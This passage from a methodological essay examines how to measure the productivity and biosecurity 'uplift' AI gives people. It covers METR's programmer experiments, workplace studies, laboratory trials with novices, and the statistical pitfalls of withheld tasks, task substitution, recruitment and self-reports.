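The main problem is that some tasks are missing from the trial. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Other programmers refused to take part, so the trial lacks some of the people who expected most from AI. The pay cut probably made both problems worse, because $50 an hour is poor compensation for losing a tool that might save days of work. METR blames rising expectations of AI more than the pay cut, but both changed between the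 experiments, so the data cannot separate their effects.

Other problems arose after the coin toss. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would be too low and AI would look less useful. Programmers also started an agent on one task and worked on another while it ran, which made it hard to say how long either took. They might count an hour of waiting as an hour of work or not count it at all, so this error could go in either direction. METR considers these problems less severe than the missing tasks and people, and concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's effect.

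### How withheld tasks change the average

Suppose programmers have 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 10 per cent of the time on 70 of them and 60 per cent on the other 30:

all 100 tasks: (70 × 10% + 30 × 60%) / 100 = 25%

If the programmers withhold 20 of the 30 tasks that AI helps with most, the trial covers only 80:

80 submitted tasks: (70 × 10% + 10 × 60%) / 80 ≈ 16%

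Programmers withhold tasks before the coin toss, so the toss cannot correct for the missing tasks. It makes the comparison fair for the 80 tasks they submit, but those tasks poorly represent the full 100. Recruiting more programmers who choose tasks in the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around 16 per cent.

The error grows if people withhold their longest tasks. If each of the 30 tasks would take three hours without AI, AI saves 61 of the 160 hours, or 38 per cent. If people withhold 20 of those tasks, it saves 25 of the remaining 100 hours, or 25 per cent.

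Researchers could correct the average if they knew which tasks were missing. In the first example, counting each of the ten remaining high-gain tasks three times restores the average to 25 per cent. But this works only if the withheld tasks resemble the submitted ones, and people presumably withhold the tasks where they expect the largest gains. If participants logged every task they did during the trial, including those they didn't submit, researchers would at least know how many were missing.

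*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the second experiment, gives some idea of how much correcting for missing tasks might matter. It estimates an overall speed-up of 6 per cent, with 12 per cent on tasks where programmers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5 per cent on the rest. For the true overall speed-up to be as high as 20 per cent, the missing tasks would have to make up about a quarter of the programmers' work, even if AI would have saved 60 per cent of the time on them.

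### Tasks where AI helps and tasks where it harms

Withheld tasks matter because AI can help with one task and make people worse at another that looks no harder. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. They randomly gave the consultants no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with brief training in how to use it. About half the consultants worked through 18 tasks on launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and drafting a press release. The others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth.

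| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average grade out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong brand, and the interview notes contained the details needed to correct the error. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer if consultants only pasted in the files and instructions. Consultants with AI wrote more persuasive recommendations even when they picked the wrong brand.

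Dell'Acqua and colleagues tried out these tasks beforehand and adjusted them until the shoe tasks were within GPT-4's abilities and the brand task was beyond them. This is a sensible way to show that AI's effect varies, but an average over the two sets would be meaningless because the team could have made it positive or negative by changing the mix of tasks. They also acknowledge that their finding of harm comes from a single task.

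Recruiting more consultants would not have helped with that. Suppose N people, half of them with AI, all do the same K tasks. Let τ² be the variance of AI's true effect from one task to another, and σ² the variance of people's average results. If researchers want to know the effect on tasks of this kind in general, the variance of their estimate is roughly:

τ²/K + 4σ²/N

Adding participants reduces only the second term. If AI's effect has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across tasks, a trial with one task has a margin of error of about 29 points in either direction, however many people take part. With 18 tasks, the part of the margin due to variation between tasks falls to about 7 points. Uplift trials tend to have few tasks. Hong and colleagues used five, and the biologists in Anthropic's trial each wrote one plan.

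### When people choose different work

People who know what AI does well also change what they work on, which is called task substitution. METR (2026) gives the example of a programmer who works eight hours a day. A document and a pull request each take an hour to write, and the programmer writes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The programmer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now writes eight pull requests.

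There are two ways to calculate the time saved. Let t⁰ and t¹ be the time a task takes without and with AI, and x⁰ and x¹ the number of such tasks people choose to do before and after they have it. METR then defines:

uplift on old tasks = Σt⁰x⁰ / Σt¹x⁰ = 8 hours / 6 hours, a gain of 33%

uplift on new tasks = Σt⁰x¹ / Σt¹x¹ = 12 hours / 8 hours, a gain of 50%

The increase in the value of the work lies between the two figures if people judge AI's abilities correctly and choose their tasks to produce the most value. The first figure is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that takes less time with AI. The second is too high because the programmer would never have written eight pull requests by hand. If value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, it rises by 41 per cent.

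The gap between these figures grows as AI improves. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the gain is 67 per cent on old tasks, 124 per cent in value and 200 per cent on new tasks. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". Such work may be worth far less than the time it would have taken by hand.

Some programmers in METR's second experiment said that they now attempted different kinds of task, chosen to suit AI agents. The tasks that programmers withheld make the measured time saving too small, but switching to tasks that suit AI can make it larger than the gain in value. The experiment's lower bound is therefore more convincing for time saved than for the value of what programmers produced.

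This problem is worse in studies of finished work, because they include only tasks that people chose when AI was available. Epoch AI, a research organisation, studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent whose code is public. It had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8 per cent of the contributors' working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

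AI may also let people attempt work they would otherwise have avoided. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 programmers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. In the month when programmers first visibly used the coding agent Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9, and it stayed higher for months. About two-thirds of the increase remained after the researchers excluded all code changes credited partly to the agent. But some programmers may adopt an agent because they have decided to start a project in an unfamiliar language, so Quispe and Xu do not present the whole increase as an effect of AI.

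Uplift trials are meant to detect dangerous projects that someone attempts only because AI has made them feasible. A security official therefore can't discount these projects, even though an employer can reasonably discount work that nobody would have paid for before AI.

### What uplift trials leave out

Programmers in METR's second experiment withheld tasks because they expected AI to help with them, which lowered the estimate of how much AI helps. Participants in an uplift trial can't do this because researchers choose the tasks. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants could decide which tasks to attempt, but the researchers counted a task they never attempted as a failure. Researchers do leave out some tasks for safety, cost or feasibility. Those reasons have little to do with how much AI helps, so the omissions could raise or lower the estimate.

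Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Suppose that 10 per cent of beginners complete the remaining work without AI and 20 per cent complete it with AI, but only 5 per cent could have set up the laboratory. If AI doesn't help with the laboratory, overall success rises from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The risk ratio is still 2, but the increase is half a percentage point instead of ten. If AI also doubles the chance of setting up the laboratory, overall success rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent and the risk ratio is 4. Supplying the materials and laboratory can therefore understate how much AI multiplies success while overstating how many people it enables to succeed. Setting up a laboratory involves a lot of planning and looking things up, which chatbots do well, so leaving it out probably understates the risk ratio.

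Testing the steps of a project separately understates uplift by leaving out any help AI would give with planning the whole project, but it can also overstate uplift by stopping mistakes from carrying over to later steps. In the laboratory trial, staff supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants who had failed to assemble DNA themselves could still attempt it. In a continuous project, the models' wrong answers about DNA assembly could have made the virus task fail too. The AI arm's higher success rate at producing the virus may therefore overstate uplift. The primary endpoint avoids this particular problem because it required success at all three core tasks.

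Proxy tasks can also make uplift look smaller or larger than it would be for the dangerous task. If the harmless task is better documented, people in the control arm can find what they need with a search engine, which makes uplift look small. But models learn from the same documents, so they may also give better advice about the harmless task, which makes uplift look large. The effect of safeguards is clearer. A public chatbot may answer questions about a harmless task and refuse similar questions about a dangerous one, so testing it on a proxy task overstates the help an attacker would get from it. Hong and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using models without the usual safety filters, so their trial estimates what the models could do if those safeguards failed.

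Trials that leave out physical work probably overstate uplift. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). In the laboratory trial, even the more favourable pooled estimate was a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task. The studies differed in participants and measures, so comparing these figures does not isolate the effect of physical work. But participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which suggests that some of what beginners lacked was easier to learn by watching.

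### Untested pathways

There are usually several ways to reach the same harmful end, and a trial can rarely cover more than one. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on the others. METR's comparison of old and new tasks makes this warning more precise. Suppose an attacker can choose between two pathways:

| Pathway | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio |
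|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 6% | 1 |
| B | 1% | 15% | 15 |
| Whichever is better | 6% | 15% | 2.5 |

A trial of pathway A finds no uplift, and a trial of pathway B finds an enormous one. Both results are correct, but neither describes an attacker who would have chosen A without AI and chooses B with it. That person's chance of success rises 2.5-fold. For anyone who can identify the better pathway:

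risk ratio on the best pathway without AI ≤ risk ratio with a free choice ≤ risk ratio on the best pathway with AI

The first inequality holds because people with AI can stay on the old pathway, so a free choice cannot leave them worse off. The second holds because, without AI, the new pathway was no better than the old one. A trial based on how past attackers worked measures the left-hand figure, so it is likely to understate uplift. A trial of the pathway that AI has improved most can overstate it. Real attackers may misjudge which pathway AI helps with, as programmers misjudge which tasks it speeds up. They would then gain less than the middle figure.

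### METR's proposed redesigns

METR lists six ways to run future studies of programmers. Uplift researchers already use two of them: giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and randomising people instead of tasks. Fixed tasks prevent participants from withholding work, but they make the result depend heavily on which tasks the researchers choose. Becker and colleagues criticise the web-server exercise in the trial by Peng and colleagues because it is unlike most software work and probably resembles code in the AI's training data. Randomising people reduces statistical power and, as METR notes, makes people more likely to refuse to take part, since some must do the whole trial without AI.

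More programmers might agree to give up AI for a while if experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Higher pay could also help uplift trials recruit people, but shorter trials would leave out even more of a long project.

METR also plans to observe programmers' ordinary work and to use questionnaires. Neither method can measure uplift among attackers, who hide their work and would not answer a survey. Questionnaires could still help researchers choose tasks. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work, partly because task substitution can inflate answers about speed. Researchers could similarly ask biologists which kinds of project they had attempted only because AI was available. The answers would be poor estimates of uplift but might reveal a pathway the trial's designers had overlooked.

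METR's remaining proposal, testing AI without human participants, looks the most useful for uplift research. These tests are cheap enough that researchers could try a model on proxy tasks for many pathways, then spend the laboratory budget on the pathways where it does best. Finding no uplift on those would be much more reassuring than finding none on a pathway chosen because it was familiar. But models that do well on written biology tests have so far given beginners only modest help in the laboratory, so people may not gain most on the pathway with the best test score. Researchers should therefore include at least one pathway that experts choose without seeing the scores.

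Building so many tasks would be expensive for one team, so the shared task libraries that practitioners proposed to Paskov and colleagues would also help here. Some tasks would need to stay private, because models trained on published ones could do well on them without being equally helpful elsewhere. One practitioner also recommended asking experts before each trial how well its tasks represent the real threat. Agreeing on this in advance would make it harder for a company to dismiss an unwelcome result by criticising the task.

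Trials that end in a written plan can also let participants choose their own pathway, because nobody has to equip a laboratory for each choice. Comparing the arms would then directly estimate the effect of AI when participants choose freely. The researchers would need graders who understand every pathway and would have to protect a wider range of sensitive plans.

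## Who takes part and who poses the risk

A trial's result also depends on whom the researchers recruit, because the same task can be routine for one person and hopeless for another. Workplace studies have often found that AI helps the least skilled workers most, but this doesn't necessarily mean that untrained people pose the greatest risk. An employer benefits from any improvement in a weak worker, but a security official is concerned with whether people improve enough to succeed at a dangerous task.

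### Who gains most at work

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied support staff who answered technical questions by chat at a large software company. An AI assistant suggested replies that staff could use, edit or ignore. Staff received the assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare those who had it with colleagues who did not have it yet. On average, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent.

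The researchers also ranked staff by their speed, success and customer ratings from before the assistant was introduced. With the assistant, the least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth showed no significant gain and resolved a slightly smaller share of problems than before. Staff who had been in the job for two months did as well with the assistant as staff with more than six months' experience did without it.

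Rankings like this can mislead because some people land in the bottom fifth through bad luck and would have improved anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found that output rose in the low, middle and high groups, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. The Alibaba experiment, *Generative AI in Action*, guards against the problem better because it assigned the assistant at random, so the effects of luck fade equally in both arms. Customer ratings there also rose most for the weakest agents. Ratings fell for the top fifth, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. These agents handled several chats at once, and using the assistant kept them away from each chat for longer, so it may have disrupted a routine that already worked.

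The software company's assistant was trained on past chats, with extra weight on those of the best performers, so it could give weak staff advice that strong staff already knew. On this account, people gain when the AI provides useful knowledge they lack, and that can happen to experts as well as beginners.

Cui and colleagues found a similar but much less certain pattern among programmers. Their three experiments gave access to GitHub Copilot in different ways:

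| Company | Programmers enrolled | Who received Copilot first | Change in pull requests among users | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | About half, for seven to eight months | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | 320 | 61%, for about five months | +18% | 19 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Randomly chosen teams, by up to six weeks | +54% | 43 |

After exclusions, 4,867 programmers remained. The headline gain of 26 per cent is an average that weights each result by one over its squared standard error, so Microsoft's result gets about 64 per cent of the weight. Accenture had begun another experiment but abandoned it after layoffs affected 42 per cent of the participants. That experiment's estimate was −39 per cent, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it lowers the overall gain to 21 per cent.

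Only Microsoft recorded its programmers' length of service. Copilot raised output by 39 per cent among users with below-median service and by 13 per cent among the others, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance (P = 0.21). The effect of having access to Copilot, whether or not staff used it, did differ significantly, at +15 per cent for newer staff and −5 per cent for longer-serving staff. That effect depends on how many people used Copilot as well as how much it helped them, and newer staff were more likely to adopt it. The newer staff were hardly novices, since the median length of service was between two and four years.

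Differences between groups are hard to measure even in large trials. If researchers compare two subgroups that each make up half of a trial, the estimated effect in each subgroup has about twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the subgroups has about four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall effect.

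### Estimating one person's gain

Estimating the effect on a single person is harder still. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* attempted this with data from METR's second trial of programmers. It gives tentative speed-ups of 12 and 5 per cent for tasks on either side of a one-hour cut-off. Its author chose that cut-off after some experimenting, partly because it produced a larger gap between the two figures, and reported no confidence intervals. In a separate model, the estimated speed-up averaged 7 per cent across programmers and was 25 per cent for the programmer whom AI helped most.

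The 57 programmers in the experiment each did an average of about seven tasks with AI and seven without. If the logarithm of the time taken, after correcting for each task's forecast length, has a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of one person's estimated effect is 0.6 × √(1/7 + 1/7), or about 0.32. Even if AI made no difference to anyone, the programmer with the largest apparent speedup would, by chance, seem to finish tasks in about half the time with AI.

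Statisticians deal with this by moving each person's estimate towards the average, which they call shrinkage:

shrunk estimate = average + w × (raw estimate − average)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across people, and s is the standard error of one person's raw estimate. If τ is 0.15 and s is 0.32, w is 0.18. If a programmer appears to take 50 per cent less time with AI and the group averages 7 per cent less, the programmer's shrunk estimate is about 17 per cent less time.

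The model behind the 25 per cent figure applies this shrinkage automatically, which makes the figure more believable than a raw maximum. In the reanalysis, the author then uses the figure to guess how much AI would have helped the programmers who stayed away. If half the tasks and programmers are missing, the overall speed-up comes to about 20 per cent. The calculation assumes that the absentees resemble the most-helped participant, and the author deliberately chose values that favour a large speed-up.

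Shrinkage gives a sensible estimate for one person but understates how much people differ. In the example, the shrunk estimates would vary less than half as much as the true effects. An employer deciding who should get a licence can accept that, but a security official wants to know how many people gain enormously, and shrinkage makes their gains look closer to average.

### Large gains that still end in failure

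The weakest support staff solved about 0.5 more problems per hour with the assistant, a 36 per cent increase. This implies that they rose from about 1.4 to about 1.9, still slightly below the 2.0 that staff averaged before they had the assistant. Their employer benefits from each extra solved problem, but the same improvement could be worthless in a project with a high minimum standard.

Suppose a project succeeds only if a person's skill, plus any help from AI, reaches 3 on some scale. Novices average 0 and experts average 2, and skill within each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. AI adds 1 to a novice's skill but only 0.5 to an expert's.

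| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 | 2.1 points |
| Experts | 16% | 31% | 1.9 | 15 points |

The novices receive twice as much help as the experts and have a much larger risk ratio, but nearly all of them still fail. The experts' risk ratio is modest, but they gain seven times as many extra successes per person as the novices.

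The laboratory evidence does not show whether AI helps the weakest participants most. Hong and colleagues checked whether AI's effect on the cell-growing task depended on participants' earlier biology experience, experience with AI or score on a nonverbal reasoning test. None of these made a significant difference. The trial could have missed a real difference, because it was too small for such comparisons and 84 per cent of participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists with doctorates gained more than students on written plans. This is the reverse of the usual workplace pattern, but neither group's gain was statistically significant.

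### The case for watching experts

People who think expert uplift matters more argue that an expert may lack only one piece of a project. Two past cases give this view some support. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. In the 1990s, scientifically trained members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to develop biological weapons. A tool that finds the mistake in a nearly workable plan could matter more to a group like that than to thousands of beginners.

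*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also argues that experts will benefit first. It suggests that people with university-level biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers, and that experts from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. This is reasoning, not a measured result, but AI does seem able to answer questions that specialists can't. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 22.1 per cent for virologists working within their own areas of expertise. If experts do benefit first, a company that waits for beginners to succeed will recognise the risk late.

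The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts, so even a small chance of success for each could add up to a greater danger. For each group:

extra successes = number who try × increase in each person's chance of success

In the example above, an expert's chance of success rises seven times as much as a novice's. Novices would produce more extra successes than experts if they outnumbered them by more than seven to one among people who try. But if the project required a skill of 5 instead of 3, novices would have to outnumber experts by about 155 to one. The number of novices matters less as the project gets harder, and it doesn't matter at all if a novice's chance of success remains zero. The formula also treats every success as equally harmful, although an expert might cause more damage.

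The claim that experts benefit first is more convincing for laboratory work than for written plans. If an AI's answers are better than an expert's own judgement, a beginner who copies them may do nearly as well as an expert who edits them. That would help explain why beginners with AI beat internet-only experts on most tests in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and why Anthropic's model made slightly fewer critical errors alone than PhD-level biologists made with its help. In the laboratory, someone still has to handle the equipment and notice when a sample looks wrong, and trained people start with a large advantage.

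Novices are also easier to study. Hong and colleagues could define them with a single limit on laboratory experience, while "expert" covers both a recent graduate and the head of a virology department. METR adds that teams of experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define in original research than in established procedures, and that such trials need closer oversight. These are good reasons to start with novices, but not evidence that novices pose the greater risk.

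There still seems to be no published randomised trial of whether AI helps experts in a physical laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) includes none in its evidence on uplift. Its closest example is CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. This shows that trained people can use such a system in the laboratory, but not how often the researchers would have succeeded without it.

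### When one participant in a hundred matters

Suppose one novice in a hundred could complete a dangerous project with AI, and none could without it. If 1,000 novices tried with AI, about ten would succeed. But a trial with 75 novices in the AI arm would have a 47 per cent chance (0.99⁷⁵) of including nobody in that arm who could complete the project.

Even if such a person takes part, one success barely changes the average and is weak evidence that AI caused it. Five people in the control arm of the laboratory trial completed the core sequence, so a single success in the AI arm could easily have come from someone who didn't need AI. A single success is much stronger evidence on a task that many people have already tried and failed to complete without AI.

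Researchers can learn more about the most able participants by comparing the same percentile in each arm. If the 90th percentile is 12 completed project steps in the control arm and 17 in the AI arm, AI has probably raised the upper end of performance, even if the averages are close. Randomisation makes this comparison fair, although the comparison doesn't show which individuals gained. With 75 people per arm, only seven or eight lie above the 90th percentile, so the result will be imprecise. It is still worth reporting alongside the average, because it concerns the people closest to succeeding.

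### Volunteers as stand-ins for attackers

The volunteers in the laboratory trial were new to lab work, but they were not a random sample of untrained people. They answered advertisements in the Boston area and were free for four hours a day, five days a week, for most of a summer. Undergraduates made up 81 per cent of them, and half were in biological sciences or related fields. They may have learned faster than a typical lone attacker would.

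An insider, such as a disgruntled employee, might have a laboratory and materials like those in the trial, but would usually also have training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats insiders as a separate danger because they can get around checks and monitoring, which makes safeguards built into an AI model less effective. Trials of AI access can measure little of that danger because it comes from what insiders are already allowed to do.

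The volunteers were persistent by ordinary standards. Active Site paid them an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. But perfect attendance would have amounted to only 156 hours, and an attacker could continue for years.

The uplift a trial measures depends on how persistent its participants are. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 5 per cent of the time without AI and 10 per cent of the time with it, independently of earlier attempts. People who give up after two attempts succeed about 10 per cent of the time without AI and 19 per cent with it. For people who make 20 attempts, the figures are 64 and 88 per cent. Greater persistence lowers the risk ratio from 1.9 to 1.4 but raises the increase in success from 9 percentage points to 24. A trial with impatient volunteers could therefore overstate the ratio for determined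 people and understate how many of them AI would help.

This assumes that AI does not affect persistence. A beginner who would otherwise give up after several failures might continue if a chatbot offers a plausible explanation for each one. That would increase uplift among ordinary volunteers more than among attackers who would have continued anyway. Researchers could look for this effect by recording how many attempts people make before they stop, and whether those with AI resume sooner after a failure.

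Participants in the laboratory trial worked alone, whereas a group can divide the work according to what each member knows. AI might add less to a group that already has the necessary skills, or it might supply the only skill the group lacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that organised groups can put information into practice by pooling skills and equipment, while lone actors are limited by their own ability to carry out the work. If so, an uplift trial of individuals can show little benefit from advice that would be enough for a well-chosen team.

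### Choosing whom to recruit

Researchers can't recruit attackers, but they can choose participants who make a dangerous effect easier to detect.

| Approach | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting separate skill groups | An estimate for each kind of attacker | Fewer people in each comparison |
| Stratifying by skill | More equal arms | Adds no able people to the trial |
| Oversampling the most able | More chances to see rare successes | Needs a test that predicts success |
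| Testing small expert teams | Evidence on people who may be closest to succeeding | Usually too few teams to detect moderate effects |

Stratifying by skill means sorting people into bands of similar skill and then randomising within each band. Without it, four exceptionally able people have a one in eight chance of all landing in the same arm. It requires little more than a short test, so there is little reason to leave it out. For practical reasons, Hong and colleagues instead stratified their trial by whether people preferred morning or afternoon sessions.

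Oversampling changes who enters the trial. Suppose one novice in a hundred could succeed with AI, and a screening test can pick out a top tenth that contains half of these people. In that top tenth, the rate is 5 per cent, and an AI arm of 75 has only a 2 per cent chance of containing none of them. Researchers can still estimate the rate for all novices if they also recruit some from the other nine-tenths:

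overall rate = 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.56% ≈ 1%

It is difficult to find a test that predicts who will succeed. In the control arm of the laboratory trial, people who did better on nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The link was similar in the AI arm but not statistically significant. A practical exercise might predict success better, since some people who do well on reasoning tests are clumsy with a pipette. Researchers could try several tests in a pilot and keep whichever best predicts how far people get.

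A trial could help test the claim that partly trained people gain more than beginners by giving the same tasks to complete beginners, biology graduates and researchers from a neighbouring field. The tasks would have to suit a wide range of skill, because a task that every researcher can finish cannot measure expert uplift. Scoring each stage separately would help, since easy stages could show differences among beginners and hard ones could do the same for experts.

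METR wants researchers to begin piloting trials of expert teams now, because the methods will need several rounds of improvement. Pass/fail results alone won't be enough. If AI raised a team's chance of success from 20 to 60 per cent, a trial with ten teams per arm would have only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With three members per team, that trial would still need 60 experts. Having each team do one project with AI and another without would keep differences between teams from affecting the comparison, but what a team learned from the AI could carry over to its project without it.

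A pilot with a few expert teams could still show whether AI helps experts work out steps they don't know how to do. Each team could list those steps before starting, and outside specialists could later judge which ones it had worked out. Some teams would have to work without AI, because experts also fill gaps by reading and asking one another. If the teams with AI worked out more of their listed steps, that would be an early warning, even if none of them finished the project.

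## Novelty, expectations and self-reports

People in an AI trial can see whether they have a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it. Blinding participants, or hiding their assignment from them, is therefore often infeasible, as practitioners told Paskov and colleagues. Hong and colleagues could blind the assessors but not the participants. Knowing which arm they are in may change how people work, and the difference between the arms then includes more than the AI's contribution.

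### Four effects and the patterns they leave

People explore a new tool with an enthusiasm that fades as it becomes familiar, which is the novelty effect. Expectation is different: someone who believes that AI will help may try harder, persist for longer or trust its answers too readily. People in the control arm may become discouraged because they feel they are missing out. And in either arm, people may change how they work because researchers are watching. In simplified form:

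measured gap = lasting effect of AI + novelty + expectation + discouragement + difference between the arms in the effect of being watched

Novelty and expectations can improve performance, but they can also hurt it, because playing with a new tool takes time and trusting it too much leads to mistakes. Each effect should produce a different pattern over time.

| Effect | AI arm | Control arm | Gap between the arms |
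|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Unusual at first, then settles | Steady | Moves towards a stable level |
| Expectation | Changes if experience changes beliefs | Mostly steady | Follows beliefs about AI, and can appear even with a fake AI |
| Discouragement | Steady | Effort falls or people leave | Widens |
| Being watched | Changes at first, then returns to normal | Does the same | Stays similar, unless being watched changes how people use AI |

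A widening gap could also mean that people are getting better at using AI, so researchers need to check which arm changed.

Early results can mislead. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's news page that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 per cent, then fell rapidly over the following days. The researchers think users were clicking because they were confused, and Microsoft stopped the experiment early. In an uplift trial, a burst of questions to a chatbot in the first week could likewise reflect curiosity or confusion.

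However, a declining effect isn't always due to novelty. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) warns that an experiment launched on a weekend can show a very similar trend. Laboratory trials have a similar problem. Hong and colleagues opened the RNA task only at session 23, so a change in the gap between the arms could come from a change in the work.

### Workplace studies that lasted for months

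The novelty effect is clearest in the office-software trial by Dillon and colleagues. In the first week, 55 per cent of workers with access used the assistant, but in the final two months weekly use was steady at about 37 per cent. The team attributes the early peak to curiosity and to training sessions at some firms. If the benefit per user stayed the same, the average effect of access would have fallen by about a third. It would have fallen less if the people who stopped were those who gained least.

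Opinions of AI tools can also improve with use. *Dear Diary* (Butler, 2024), a randomised trial with a three-week diary at a large software company, found that programmers came to see AI coding tools as more useful and enjoyable as they used them, though their trust in the code did not change. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 95 engineers twice, six months apart. The engineers remained positive about their productivity even as their experience of the work got worse, especially their concentration and mental load. This seems to be some evidence against a passing enthusiasm, though it is limited because both rounds of the survey admitted only current users of AI assistants, which excluded anyone who had lost interest and stopped.

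None of these studies separates all four effects. Dillon and colleagues come closest to isolating the novelty effect because they randomised access and tracked use every week, but they did not vary what workers expected. The short-lived speed gain in the Cursor study is also consistent with a novelty effect, but that study had no random assignment.

### What programmers believed and what the clock showed

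In METR's first experiment, Becker and colleagues asked programmers to forecast the effect of AI before each task and to estimate it again after the study. They also asked outside experts for forecasts. The table converts the answers into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
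| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The programmers were wrong by about 40 percentage points even after many hours of using the tools. The experts did worse, although METR offered them at least $50 each for an accurate forecast.

The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time tasks actually took, both with and without AI. They also recorded the measured times themselves. But they had difficulty estimating how long the same task would have taken without AI, a potential outcome that nobody observes. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for working faster.

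Becker and colleagues think this optimism contributed to the slowdown. Programmers were free not to use AI when it was allowed, so those who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped. Several also said they overused AI because they were in the experiment. High expectations and being observed may therefore have made AI look worse in this experiment, although the slowdown was not clearly different for programmers who said they had used AI normally. Novelty is a less likely explanation, since programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

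Surveys are nevertheless the most common evidence on programmers' productivity, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of two such tools. *Vibe Coding* finds a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest self-reported gains and the lowest independent measurements. It argues that newer models cannot explain the gap, because Anthropic's survey of its own staff and METR's experiment used comparable models and differed "by measurement method alone". That claim is too strong, since the two studies also covered different people doing different work. METR's experiment is more convincing because it compared programmers' beliefs about their own productivity with measurements of it.

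### METR's survey of technical workers

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. METR asked them in three ways how the value of their work with AI compared with what they would produce without it. One question was how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value. For speed, the median estimate was that they worked 3 times as fast with AI.

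On one of the value questions, the median respondent also put the figure at 1.3 for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what programmers in METR's first experiment believed at about that time. They thought AI cut task time by 20 per cent, which is equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast, but the measurements showed a slowdown. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the experiment does not prove the respondents wrong, but it is a good reason to doubt them.

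METR gives several more reasons for caution about self-reports. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR also designed two questions to produce roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably.

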